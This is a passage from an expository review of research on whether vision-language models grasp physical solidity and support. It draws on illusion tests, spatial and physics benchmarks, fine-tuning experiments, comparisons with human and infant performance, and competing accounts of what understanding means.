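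Sun and colleagues also instructed the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely only on the image. On illusions of size, GPT-5's score on altered pictures rose from 1.98% to 65.95%, and they conclude that it had the visual ability all along. But its score on the original pictures fell from 98.35% to 14.05%. The average of the two scores fell from 50.2% to 40.0%, below the 50% a model would get by giving one answer every time. The instruction seems to have switched GPT-5 from usually answering "same" to usually answering "different". The controls, which had neither the surrounding shapes nor the special instruction, are better evidence of ability. In them, GPT-5 got all the original size comparisons right and 59.92% of the altered ones.

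Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave Gemini Flash models tools for drawing lines on a picture, cropping it and comparing the pieces. In the Hering illusion, straight lines look bent against a fan of rays. In altered versions where the lines really were bent, the models usually drew a straight reference line in the right place and cropped the picture so that the bent line visibly curved away from it. They then often answered that the line was straight.

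Here the model had itself made the crop that showed the curve, so it can't have failed for lack of a close look. It may still have failed to see the curve, and Wang and Wang don't report how often this happened. They attribute the errors to training data in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is one. Another of their examples is less convincing. The model called two greys "effectively the same" when their values differed by one step out of 256, which is reasonable because no person could tell them apart.

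Newer models do better when the question is clear. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on newly drawn versions of 25 illusions. When asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time and Haiku between 3% and 13%. When the question was which line looks longer, the illusory answers returned, as they would with people. Some earlier errors may therefore have come from confusion about whether a question concerned the picture or how people see it.

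The models still recognise famous figures, though. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs make a triangle seem to appear. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the effect, but the models still reported a triangle 90% to 100% of the time. His test also leaves out the pictures that GPT-5 found hardest. The images with a real difference in length or size had no misleading surroundings, so a model could answer from memory on the illusions and from vision on the rest.

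### From illusions to solidity and support

Illusions show that a familiar picture can bias a model towards the usual answer, and a mug on a table is also familiar. LLaVA-NeXT's labelling of almost every ImplausiBench video as plausible is consistent with such a bias. But an illusion is a famous figure with a known answer, whereas no web page gives the answer for a particular mug and table. The expectation that mugs rest on tables is more general, and visual evidence may overcome it more easily. Most of the illusions also require comparing lengths, colours or angles in a flat drawing, while judging solidity requires assessing depth and contact between objects.

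A model that expected normal scenes would miss violations, but in the clipping test GPT-5.5 often reported violations where there were none. Difficulty in judging depth explains these false alarms better than an expectation of normal scenes does.

Researchers could separate the two causes by adapting VI-Probe's controls. They could render a mug sunk into a table by varying amounts, two plain blocks overlapping in the same way, and versions of both in which the objects only touch. A model that detected the overlap in the blocks but not in the mug and table would probably be relying on learned expectations. A model that missed both would more likely be failing to locate the boundary between the objects.

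## Whether newer models, longer reasoning or training close the gap

The competing explanations for low scores lead to different expectations about progress. If a model already extracts the necessary information from a picture but uses it badly, a better model or more reasoning should soon fix the problem. If it can't extract that information, more reasoning won't supply it, and training should help mainly on the kind of task used in training.

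So far the results are mixed. Reasoning brings models close to people at telling which object is left of, above or in front of another, but it did not help them find the chair seen from the wrong angle. Training on block towers greatly improved models on the trained task but improved them much less on related ones. The best models of 2026 are better than their predecessors at judging impossible videos but still fall well short of people.

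Neither expectation gives a clean test. A new model may succeed because it learned something the older one hadn't, so its success doesn't show that the older one had a hidden ability. Poor transfer may also come from the training method, since training a model on one answer format for thousands of steps can make it worse at giving any other.

### Reasoning about left, right and depth

The beetroot in and beside the bin comes from RocketScience, a benchmark of 482 image-caption pairs that Hoehing and colleagues released in September 2025. They took new photographs with a phone, so that models could not have seen them in training. Each item has two photographs and two captions, and the model must choose the right caption for each photograph and the right photograph for each caption. It gets credit only if all four answers are correct. The table shows the percentage of items that models and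 people got right:

| | Left or right | Above or below | Depth | Near or far | Order | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 40 | 24 | 40 | 7 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 44 | 68 | 39 | 56 | 52 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 87 | 76 | 76 | 80 | 83 |
| o4-mini | 97 | 91 | 89 | 68 | 88 | 89 |
| People | 96 | 98 | 95 | 100 | 92 | 95 |

Hoehing and colleagues say that models answering without reasoning perform at chance, which they put at 17%. That figure is right for contrastive encoders but, as with Winoground, guessing on four separate questions would give only about 6%. GPT-4o's 19% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 24% are low but well above guessing. Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 0%, worse than guessing. A model that nearly always chose the same option would get this result, because the first option is correct for exactly two of the four questions in every item.

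The cleanest evidence that reasoning helps comes from GPT-4o, whose score rose from 19% to 51% when it was instructed to reason before answering. The same instruction raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 20% to 44%. It said nothing about what was in the pictures, so both models must have extracted more information from them than they used when answering immediately. Models that reason by default scored higher still, with o4-mini close to human performance, but they were also trained differently from GPT-4o, so reasoning may not explain all of their advantage.

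Hoehing and colleagues then separated locating the objects from relating them. They asked GPT-4o and o4-mini to draw a box around each object in the left-right items, and checked whether the two boxes were the right way round. GPT-4o's boxes were correct 96.1% of the time when the first object named was on the left and 90.6% of the time when it was on the right. If each item has one photograph of each kind and the errors are independent, reading the answers off these boxes would solve about

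$$0.961 \times 0.906 \approx 87\%$$

of the items. GPT-4o actually solved 8%, or 44% when told to reason. Its boxes were nearly as good as those of o4-mini, which solved 97%. Hoehing and colleagues conclude that the weak point is working out the relation, not finding the objects.

This is stronger evidence of unused information than a successful probe, because GPT-4o wrote the coordinates itself. But it only covers left and right. A bounding box doesn't show which of two objects is nearer the camera, and the instruction to reason helped GPT-4o least with depth. Depth also matters more than left and right for judging solidity, since a mug in front of a box and a mug sunk into it can occupy the same part of the picture.

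### Why reasoning did not help with the misplaced chair

In the two-view test by Khangaonkar and colleagues, GPT-5 did no better at high reasoning effort than at low. This may differ from the RocketScience result partly because GPT-5 was already reasoning at the lowest setting tested, whereas GPT-4o's score jumped when it went from no reasoning to some. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version of Qwen3-VL 8B with long reasoning scored slightly lower than the version without it.

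The number of possible answers doesn't explain much either. RocketScience always offers two options and the two-view test offers up to 26, but models' scores on the two-view test depended little on how many objects were labelled with letters.

A more likely explanation is that some visual facts are easier to put into words than others. To decide whether a mug is left of a box, a model can write down where each one is and compare the positions. For the chair, it has to estimate how far the camera moved, work out how the chair should look from there, and compare that with the image. A phrase such as "facing the window" is too vague for this. If the model's initial estimate of the angle is wrong or too coarse, further reasoning starts from the same error.

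Impossible scenes also differ in how much reasoning could help. The description "there is nothing under the glass" is enough to identify a floating glass, so reasoning could well help a model that had noticed the empty space. But to judge whether a mug touches a tabletop or sinks a centimetre into it, a model must first see the boundary between them accurately.

### Chain reactions and the newest models

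*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models, including the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, on predicting what happens next from a still picture. All the scenes are possible, so the test doesn't measure whether a model notices when a scene is impossible. It does require some of the same knowledge, such as when an object tips over and what blocks its path.

Each picture is a flat drawing on a grid. Someone pushes a ball, which sets off a chain of three to five mechanisms, such as ledges, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes. The model must predict which people in the scene will die, and a physics simulator provides the correct answers. The 854 pictures form 427 minimal pairs, in which a slight difference in one measurement changes whether one person dies. In one pair, a ball drops into the bucket of a spiked seesaw. The seesaw tips and kills the person below when its counterweight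 is 1.25 squares wide, but not when it is 1.5 squares wide.

A model that gives the same prediction for both pictures is right about that person half the time, but never gets the whole pair right. The table shows both measures as percentages, first without help and then after a hint that sets out the deciding calculation:

| | Pictures | Person whose fate changes | Whole pair | Same person, with hint | Whole pair, with hint |
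|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 854 | 60 | 16 | 85 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 854 | 61 | 16 | 85 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 854 | 59 | 13 | 88 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 854 | 75 | 39 | 80 | 42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 854 | 75 | 40 | 81 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 124 | 69 | 24 | 85 | 47 |
| Gemini-4 Argon | 124 | 71 | 34 | 92 | 56 |

Newer models were not always better. GPT-6 Astra got three times as many whole pairs right as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Claude Opus 5.5 did no better than the much older Opus 4.1. Every model was prompted to reason step by step, and the OpenAI and Gemini 4 models ran at high reasoning effort, so a lack of reasoning can't explain most of the errors.

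Misreading the picture doesn't seem to be the main problem either. When Ferrara replaced the picture with exact coordinates in text, three Claude models gained at most six points without hints. Hinting at the deciding step, for example whether the ball outweighs the counterweight, helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 15 points but the other two by six or less. Writing out the calculation helped all three a lot. Ferrara concludes that the models lack the step from a picture to the number that decides the outcome.

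However, the hint not only shows the method but also supplies quantities that no still picture can show, such as the speed of a ball when it reaches a ledge. Without the hint, a model must calculate these from the stated rules through several mechanisms, and a small error can reverse the answer because every pair is close to a tipping point. Ferrara did not test people, who might also do badly without pencil and paper. DominoBench therefore shows that the newest models can't reliably make precise quantitative predictions, but it provides little evidence about whether they have the everyday knowledge that lets people see at a glance that a floating mug is impossible.

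### Training models to judge block towers

If training teaches a model how objects support one another, the model should also do better on pictures it wasn't trained on. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) checked this with two small models, Qwen2-VL 2B and 7B, in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*.

The two tasks used similar simulated blocks. In the first, the model gets a picture of a tower of two to seven blocks and predicts whether it will fall. In the second, it gets a picture of a pyramid with one red block and predicts whether any other block would fall without the red one. Each training run used 10,000 pictures with the correct answers and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

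Before training, the 7B model scored around chance on both tasks. Afterwards, it got between 61% and 91% right, depending on the task and the number of blocks. On many tower sizes it beat people, who averaged only 63% on the towers and 72% on the pyramids. How far the improvement carried over depended on what changed:

- **Taller towers.** Models trained on two to four blocks did worse as towers grew but stayed ahead of the untrained model.
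- **Photographs of real towers.** A model trained on simulated towers of two to four blocks beat chance only on real towers of four.
- **The other task.** Models trained only on towers failed on pyramids, and models trained only on pyramids failed on towers.

The last failure is the most informative because the two tasks overlap. In the smallest pyramid, removing the red block leaves two blocks, so the question is almost the same as whether a two-block tower will stand. A model that had learned a general rule about support should have benefited from this similarity. Training the 7B model on a mixture of the two tasks gave good results on each, and somewhat better results on the photographs, so the model had enough capacity for both.

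The 7B model transferred better to the photographs when Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained it on people's judgments of the simulated towers than when they trained it on the correct answers, even though people had agreed with the correct answer only 63.5% of the time. A higher score on the training task did not bring better transfer. People's judgments may have helped more because people rely on cues that also work in photographs, while training on the correct answers rewards the model for using any regularity in the simulated pictures.

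### Learning by moving the blocks

Perhaps models need to act on objects, as children do, instead of learning from pictures labelled with answers. The same group tested this idea in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, February 2026). They trained Qwen3-VL 8B to place blocks by trial and error and compared it with a version that learned from examples of the best move.

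In one task, the top block of a tower is off-centre, and the model gives a number that says how far to move it sideways. In another, a block lies on the floor beside the tower, and the model has to move it sideways to the centre. During trial-and-error training, the model proposed 16 answers for each picture and received a reward for each one. If the resulting tower was stable and *d* was the block's distance from the best position, the reward was

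$$r = 20\,e^{-d^2}$$

so a perfect move earned 20, while an unstable result earned zero or less. The researchers also trained models to say whether a tower was stable. In each cell below, the first figure is for trial and error and the second for learning from examples:

| Tested on | Trained to judge stability | Trained to move the top block | Trained to move the floor block sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
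| Judging stability (% correct) | 94.3 / 96.9 | 78.8 / 62.4 | 50.3 / 59.6 |
| Moving the top block (reward out of 20) | 10.6 / 12.2 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 0.0 / −0.1 |
| Moving the floor block sideways (reward out of 20) | −0.4 / −0.4 | −0.2 / −0.3 | 20.0 / 20.0 |

Both methods produced nearly perfect scores on the trained task, but neither transferred reliably. Learning to move the top block helped somewhat with judging stability, and vice versa, which makes sense because both depend on how far that block is off-centre. The size of this benefit is uncertain, because the paper gives the trial-and-error model's transfer score for judging stability as 78.8% in its table and 62.4% in its text. Learning to move the top block did not help with moving the floor block, although the tasks differed mainly in that the floor block had further to go.

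Some failures came from the form of the answer, so a transfer test can make a model's knowledge look narrower than it is. A model trained by trial and error to move the floor block both sideways and upwards averaged 5.4 out of 20 when asked for the sideways distance alone, largely because it kept giving two numbers. Counting only valid answers raised its average to 12.8. The version trained on examples scored 19.3 without that correction.

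Models trained to judge the stability of simulated towers scored 60% and 59% on photographs of real towers, below the human average. The task was the same yes-or-no judgment, so format can't explain these weak results. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also found that a simple probe could predict a tower's stability from the model's activations even before training. They caution that a few pixels along the middle of these pictures are enough to determine the answer, so the probe may have detected only the position of an edge, rather than anything about support.

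One result suggested more general learning. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an older model, learned to judge stability in fewer steps if it had first learned to move the top block, though the benefit didn't show in its answers until it had practised the new task.

All these models were small, and most of the training was narrow, so larger models with more varied training might still learn a general rule. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that small models already know how support works and only need practice in answering questions. If they did, training on one set of towers should have enabled them to answer questions about most of the others.

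### Training on impossible videos

Many models process each frame of a video separately and lose track of which object is which. The training method in *TRAVL* addresses this by adding two processing steps between the vision encoder and the language model. The first relates different parts of a frame to one another. The second uses a tracking program to follow points through the video, and lets a patch exchange information only with patches on the same path. This links a ball's patches from one frame to the next, which should make it easier to detect that the ball has vanished or jumped. Training changes only the new steps and the layer that connects them to the language model.

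The training set has 3,482 videos, some real and some generated with violations, and 19,708 questions and answers. After training, LLaVA-NeXT correctly described the violation in 52.7% of ImplausiBench's impossible videos, up from 3.3%. But its score on the possible videos fell by about as much, so the average of the two halves barely changed.

LLaVA-NeXT improved more on the simpler task of labelling each video as plausible or implausible. Training with the tracking method raised its average score across the two halves of the benchmark from 54.4% to 70.7%. Ordinary training on the same data raised it to 64.3%, so the tracking method accounts for about six of the 16 points gained. The model therefore became better at telling the two halves apart, as well as more likely to report a problem.

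It is less clear what the model learned to distinguish. In both the training data and ImplausiBench, the impossible videos came from AI generators and the possible ones from cameras, and the two sets shared several generators, so recognizing generated footage would raise the labelling score. The main results in *TRAVL* are all on ImplausiBench. Testing on rendered videos such as those in IntPhys 2, where the possible and impossible versions look alike, would show much better whether the training carried over.

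### Supplying written rules

A model might also fail because it doesn't retrieve the relevant rule when needed. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supplies the rule in writing without changing the model's weights.

The system uses a library built from the training videos in *TRAVL*. Each entry has a description of the scene, a list of events and the objects involved, a physical rule, and lists of signs that the rule holds or fails. When the system receives a new video, it writes the same kind of description and event list. It finds the 50 library entries with the most similar descriptions and questions, ranks them by how well their events match, and picks three that involve different kinds of rule. The model then checks the new video against those three rules before answering.

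The table shows the results before and after for two models with about eight billion parameters. The last two columns give the percentage of possible videos the model accepted and of impossible videos it rejected:

| | Overall score | Possible videos accepted | Impossible videos rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, ImplausiBench | 55.0 → 59.0 | 98.7 → 99.3 | 28.7 → 32.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, IntPhys 2 | 49.9 → 54.0 | 75.9 → 81.0 | 23.9 → 26.9 |
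| Qwen3-VL, GRASP | 48.4 → 58.0 | 94.5 → 66.4 | 2.2 → 49.6 |
| InternVL3.5, ImplausiBench | 54.3 → 58.3 | 95.3 → 99.3 | 32.1 → 28.7 |
| InternVL3.5, IntPhys 2 | 49.9 → 53.5 | 98.6 → 82.0 | 1.2 → 24.9 |
| InternVL3.5, GRASP | 49.7 → 57.2 | 98.1 → 49.9 | 1.3 → 64.4 |

For IntPhys 2 and GRASP, the overall score is the average of the last two columns, and guessing gives 50%. For ImplausiBench, it is how often the model picks the correct answer from seven options, where guessing gives 14.3%, so these figures aren't comparable with *TRAVL*'s scores for free descriptions.

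The overall scores rose in every case, but Wang and colleagues overstate how consistent the improvement was. They write that the models became better at rejecting impossible videos on all three benchmarks, though InternVL3.5 became slightly worse at this on ImplausiBench. A third model, LLaVA-OneVision-2, hardly benefited because it called nearly every video plausible with or without the rules.

On GRASP, the rules made Qwen3-VL better at telling impossible videos from possible ones, as well as more likely to reject both. Without the rules, it rejected 2.2% of the impossible videos and 5.5% of the possible ones, so it showed no sign of telling them apart. With the rules, it rejected 49.6% and 33.6%. Choosing relevant library entries also helped. When the model was given entries without the extra description of the new video, it scored about four points higher on GRASP with matched entries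 than with random ones.

Even so, the models stayed far below the roughly 80% that people scored on GRASP, and only a little above guessing on IntPhys 2. Reminding the model that solid objects block each other is evidently not enough. The model also has to determine that the ball reached the brick and came out on the other side, and the small model that writes the system's list of events may get this wrong.

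### How close the best scores are to people's

Raw scores are hard to compare across benchmarks because guessing and human performance differ from one to the next. A simple way to put them on one scale is to calculate how much of the distance from guessing to people a model has covered:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{chance}}{\text{people} - \text{chance}}$$

| | Model | Score | Chance | People | Share covered (%) |
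|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RocketScience | o4-mini | 89 | 6 | 95 | 93 |
| Winoground, group score | GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 16.67 | 85.5 | 77 |
| IntPhys 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 77.4 | 50 | 96.4 | 59 |
| IntPhys-X, first part | Gemini-4 Argon | 65.3 | 50 | 94.8 | 34 |
| Two-view test | GPT-5 | 34.2 | 7.9 | 84.8 | 34 |
| GRASP, Level 2 | Qwen3-VL 8B with written rules | 58.0 | 50 | about 80 | about 27 |

RocketScience is the only one of these tests on which a model has come near human level, which happened in 2025. The best models are also near human level on the part of Video-HOCA where they choose the right description when something is wrong with an object itself. Both tests give the model hints about what to look for, two captions in RocketScience and a list of possible faults in Video-HOCA.

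The figures for IntPhys 2 and IntPhys-X come from late-2026 models, so they show the current gap between models and people. On IntPhys 2 the gap is shrinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash had closed about 12% of it in 2025, compared with 59% for GPT-6 Astra, if both scores are for the main set. That improvement is too large to fit the claim that models of this general kind can't learn to judge such events, though some of it could come from training on the public answers.

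The other scores are weaker evidence about current models. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all date from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on ImplausiBench's impossible videos among models without extra training on such videos. The GRASP result comes from a small open-weight model. The two-view score in particular may be out of date, since most of the progress on IntPhys 2 came from models newer than GPT-5.

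## What a comparison with people can show about understanding

When people pass a test of impossible scenes and a model fails it, concluding that the model doesn't understand solid objects assumes that both took the same test and that a model with the relevant knowledge would have passed. Inferring understanding from a high score is no safer. The detector that picked out the original IntPhys's impossible clips by their graininess was almost always right, even though it had no information about objects.

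### How people took the tests

For Winoground, Thrush and colleagues showed crowdworkers one image and one caption at a time and asked whether they matched. At least ten people judged each of the 1,600 combinations, and the share who answered "yes" served as the matching score. Each worker had completed at least 1,000 earlier jobs with a 98% approval rate and had to pass a ten-question trial with at most one mistake.

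Pooling people's answers produces graded scores like those a model such as CLIP gives by default, but it also hides individual mistakes. If mistakes were independent, a person who answered 90% of the questions correctly would get all four right on only about 66% of items (0.9 to the fourth power), while ten such people pooled together would pass almost every item. The human group score of 85.5 comes from pooled answers, so a typical participant would probably score lower.

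Judging one image-caption pair at a time, by contrast, lowered the human score. All ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs, and a tie counts as a failure. Thrush and colleagues expect people to score substantially higher if they see both images and both captions together. These effects could easily change the size of the 16-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the crowd, but they can't explain the 71-point gap in 2022, when the best model scored below chance.

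On IntPhys 2, people did about 41 points better than the best multimodal language model of 2025. Bordes and colleagues had each person rate up to 96 videos, in random order, from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). The procedures differed in several ways:

| Difference | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| A majority of three people decided each human verdict | Widens it, by up to about 8 points |
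| Each person saw all four versions of a scene, but models saw one video at a time | Widens it |
| People first watched ten plausible videos, while models got longer instructions | Probably widens it |
| People watched whole videos, while models received selected frames | May widen it, though most models did worse with more frames |
| Each model got credit for its best run | Narrows it, by two or three points for a model that guesses |

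The first figure comes from a short calculation. If each person is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

This equals the reported 96.4% when *p* is about 88.6%. If people tended to make the same mistakes, the typical individual would have scored closer to 96.4%.

The benefit of seeing all four versions is harder to estimate, because they could be far apart in a session. A generous allowance is to treat every judgment as a direct comparison between a possible video and an impossible one. In the standard statistical model of such judgments, each video gives a noisy impression of plausibility, and comparing two makes the signal stronger relative to the noise by a factor of √2. Without that advantage, one person judging one video would score

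$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.886)}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 80\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both allowances are probably too large, yet they still leave 24 of the 41 points between people and Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the procedure can't explain the gap of 2025. It could explain most of the 19 points that separate people from GPT-6 Astra, whose 77.4% is close to what this lone person would score.

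### Competence and performance

Even on an identical test, a model could fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". A baby who keeps dropping toys may know that they will fall but have poor control of its hands.

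To recognize that a mug sunk into a table is impossible, a model has to know that two solid objects can't occupy the same space. It also has to get several other things right:

- It has to receive an image sharp enough to show where the mug meets the table.
- It has to separate the mug from the table and locate both in depth.
- It has to take "Could this scene exist?" as a question about whole, solid objects, and not about whether someone could glue half a mug to a table.
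- It has to give the picture more weight than the expectation that mugs rest on tables.
- It has to put its conclusion into the required form of answer.

Suppose a model knows the principle perfectly and gets each of these five steps right 90% of the time. It will complete all five for 59% of pictures, and if it guesses on the rest, it will score about 80%. A model could therefore score about as well as GPT-6 Astra while knowing the principle perfectly and making only occasional mistakes in the steps. To score only 55.6%, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on IntPhys 2, a model with the same knowledge would have to get each step wrong about a third of the time, or get one step wrong almost always. Locating objects in depth is the most likely candidate for that step, because models often reported that objects were clipping through each other when they were only close together on the screen.

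Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer. One is to limit machines to what people can perceive. Changes too small for people to see can make an image classifier label a picture of a cat as a dog. When researchers put a simulated human retina in front of classifiers, the changes needed to fool the classifiers also made the cat look like a dog to people. Repairing the original IntPhys had a similar purpose, because people would hardly notice a change of one or two grey levels.

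Researchers can also test people under the same limits as a machine. Some classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why they label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. Luo and colleagues similarly gave people the same sampled frames as the models, which ruled out missing frames as the cause of the models' failures.

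The third approach is to adapt the task to each participant. In one line of research, people's ability to recognize an object dropped suddenly as the visible patch of it shrank, while a network's declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches using people's results. When others chose patches using the network's results, its accuracy dropped suddenly too. An equivalent test for impossible scenes would use only objects and positions that a model already describes correctly, and then ask the model whether the scene could exist.

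Some failures remain after simpler explanations are ruled out. Firestone's example is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best of nine image-recognition networks was not significantly above chance after a million. There were only two possible answers, and the shapes were easy to see. These networks are much older than current vision-language models, but the case shows how much stronger such a failure is as evidence than one that has a simpler explanation.

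Woo, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *A benchmark dataset for perceiving object spatial relationships*, come close to this standard with a test of spatial relationships, including support. A person or model is given a picture of, say, one object supporting another, and has to choose which of two other pictures shows the same relation. The objects, viewpoints and backgrounds differ from those in the first picture, and there is no written question to misread. Forty people averaged 97% and the best model scored 67.5%, where guessing would score 50%. However, the people knew they had to match the relation, whereas the models had no training on the task. The models were also purely visual, such as image classifiers and V-JEPA, so the result is weak evidence about models that write answers.

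### What longer looking shows

Infant researchers have a similar dispute about what a measurement shows. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues that the field should abandon the method. Researchers who use it infer surprise from longer looking, and knowledge from surprise, and he considers both steps weak. People also stare out of fear, desire or disgust. He cites a simulation that reproduced the results of the rotating-screen experiments using only processes of activation and inhibition, without any concept of an object. This shows that the results don't require such a concept, though infants may still have one.

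Paulus also points out that children sometimes fail to show the same knowledge years later, when they have to act on it. In a study he cites by Hood and colleagues, two-year-olds searching for a dropped object showed no knowledge of solidity, which four-month-olds seem to have when researchers measure looking. Defenders of early knowledge reply that searching is more demanding. Paulus objects that if they can dismiss every failure this way, no result could count against their view. Claims that a model has hidden competence run the same risk, so anyone who makes one should specify a test that would change their mind if the model failed it.

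Margoni and colleagues defend the method but accept that each finding needs controls for simpler explanations. They describe two experiments that visual novelty explains poorly:

- **A box in mid-air.** Infants aged four and a half months watched a gloved hand release a box, either on a platform or in the air beside it. The box stayed still both times. The infants looked longer at the box in the air, but not if the hand kept hold of it. They had no familiarization trials, so neither event was more familiar from the experiment.
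- **A toy bug and three cylinders.** Infants aged 11 months first saw a medium-sized cylinder roll into a toy bug and push it halfway along a track. They then looked longer if a small cylinder pushed the bug to the end than if a large one did. If the medium cylinder had also pushed it to the end, they looked equally long at both. The final events were the same, so the difference must have come from what the infants had seen before.

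In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months and separated the effects of unexpectedness and newness within the same experiments. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one, and about 1.7 seconds longer at a new but expected event than at the last familiar one. The effect of unexpectedness was smaller in older infants, but age didn't predict the effect of newness. The effect of newness was larger in studies that repeated the familiar event until infants lost interest, but the effect of unexpectedness didn't depend on this repetition.

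If infants looked longer at unexpected events only because those events seemed new, the same factors should have predicted both effects. They did not, so the analysis is good evidence against a pure novelty explanation. It is weaker evidence about solidity, because it combines tests about objects with tests about how people and other agents behave. One of two checks for publication bias also suggested that studies with small or negative effects of expectation were missing.

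A model's prediction error raises the same problem, since both unusual motion and a broken physical rule can increase it. Bordes and colleagues plotted V-JEPA's error through several videos of a ball that goes out of sight. The error rose when the ball entered the picture and sped up, but when the ball should have reappeared, the error was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones.

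The experiment with the cylinders suggests a better test, in which researchers would show a model the same final clip after two different beginnings, only one of which makes the ending impossible. Any difference in the model's error could then not be due to how the ending looks. Hristov and colleagues used similar logic in their test with a platform and an opening, and V-JEPA 2 failed that test when measured by its error.

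### Three accounts of understanding

People who agree about all these results may still disagree about whether a model understands solidity, because they mean different things by the word.

On one account, understanding solidity means judging cases correctly and reliably, however much they vary. Average accuracy is a lenient measure of this. If GPT-6 Astra's mistakes on IntPhys 2 are independent, its accuracy of 77.4% means that it judges all four videos correctly in about 36% of scenes, compared with about 86% for the human majority. Irrelevant changes also shouldn't affect the answers, but Bordes and colleagues found that models can be very sensitive to differences between near-identical videos that people would probably not notice. A model that judged all the videos in each scene correctly, even with new objects and new kinds of violation, would understand solidity on this account, however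 it worked internally.

Others require an internal model of the scene that supports predictions and changes them when the scene changes. The graininess detector would fail this requirement even with a perfect score. An AI model would meet it if it predicted that a ball will stop at a platform but fall through an opening, and if altering its internal record of the platform changed the prediction. V-JEPA 2's results with the platform and the opening are evidence that it does not meet this requirement.

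On a third account, knowledge shows in action. Someone who understands solidity searches for a dropped ball on top of the shelf, not underneath. Infants provide some evidence of this kind. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, report that infants explore more after a violation, and they argue that this is a search for an explanation and not just general excitement. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained small models to move a tower's top block, but the models couldn't then move a block from the floor. They showed skill at one task more than a general grasp of support. The Gemini models that cropped a picture to show a curved line explored it as an infant might, but they often didn't use the result and called the line straight.

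The third account also helps explain why the same score can mean less for a model than for a person. Paulus argues that researchers usually develop a measure of an ability because they have already seen that ability in everyday life. Adults routinely put mugs on tables, so nobody relies on IntPhys 2 to learn whether they understand solidity. For most vision-language models, nearly all the evidence of such understanding comes from test scores.

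### Whether understanding can be partial

The best argument that models don't understand solidity is that solidity is a general principle. Someone who has grasped it doesn't need a separate lesson for each arrangement of objects, so one failure on an easy new case can be stronger evidence than many successes on familiar ones. Small models that learned to judge towers failed on pyramids made of similar blocks, and GPT-5.5 often reported glitches in game frames where nothing passed through anything else. On this view, the models succeed by using cues that happen to work in some scenes.

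The best argument on the other side is that human understanding is patchy too. Infants expect an unsupported box to fall long before they can tell whether an unevenly weighted one will, and psychologists credit them with partial knowledge of support. Adults often misjudge whether simulated block towers will fall. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls the habit of judging other minds by an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation". If patchy results ruled out understanding, they would rule it out for infants, and for adults on some tasks.

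This reply refutes the claim that any failure disproves understanding, but it doesn't show that models' uneven performance is the same kind as people's. Infants' early rule about support leads them to accept some boxes that should fall and reject some that would stay up, but the rule is still about support, and it predicts which boxes will surprise them. GPT-5.5's false alarms also seem to follow a rule, one about how close objects are on the screen. A model could apply that rule perfectly without representing either object as solid, so the rule isn't an early form of the concept of solidity.
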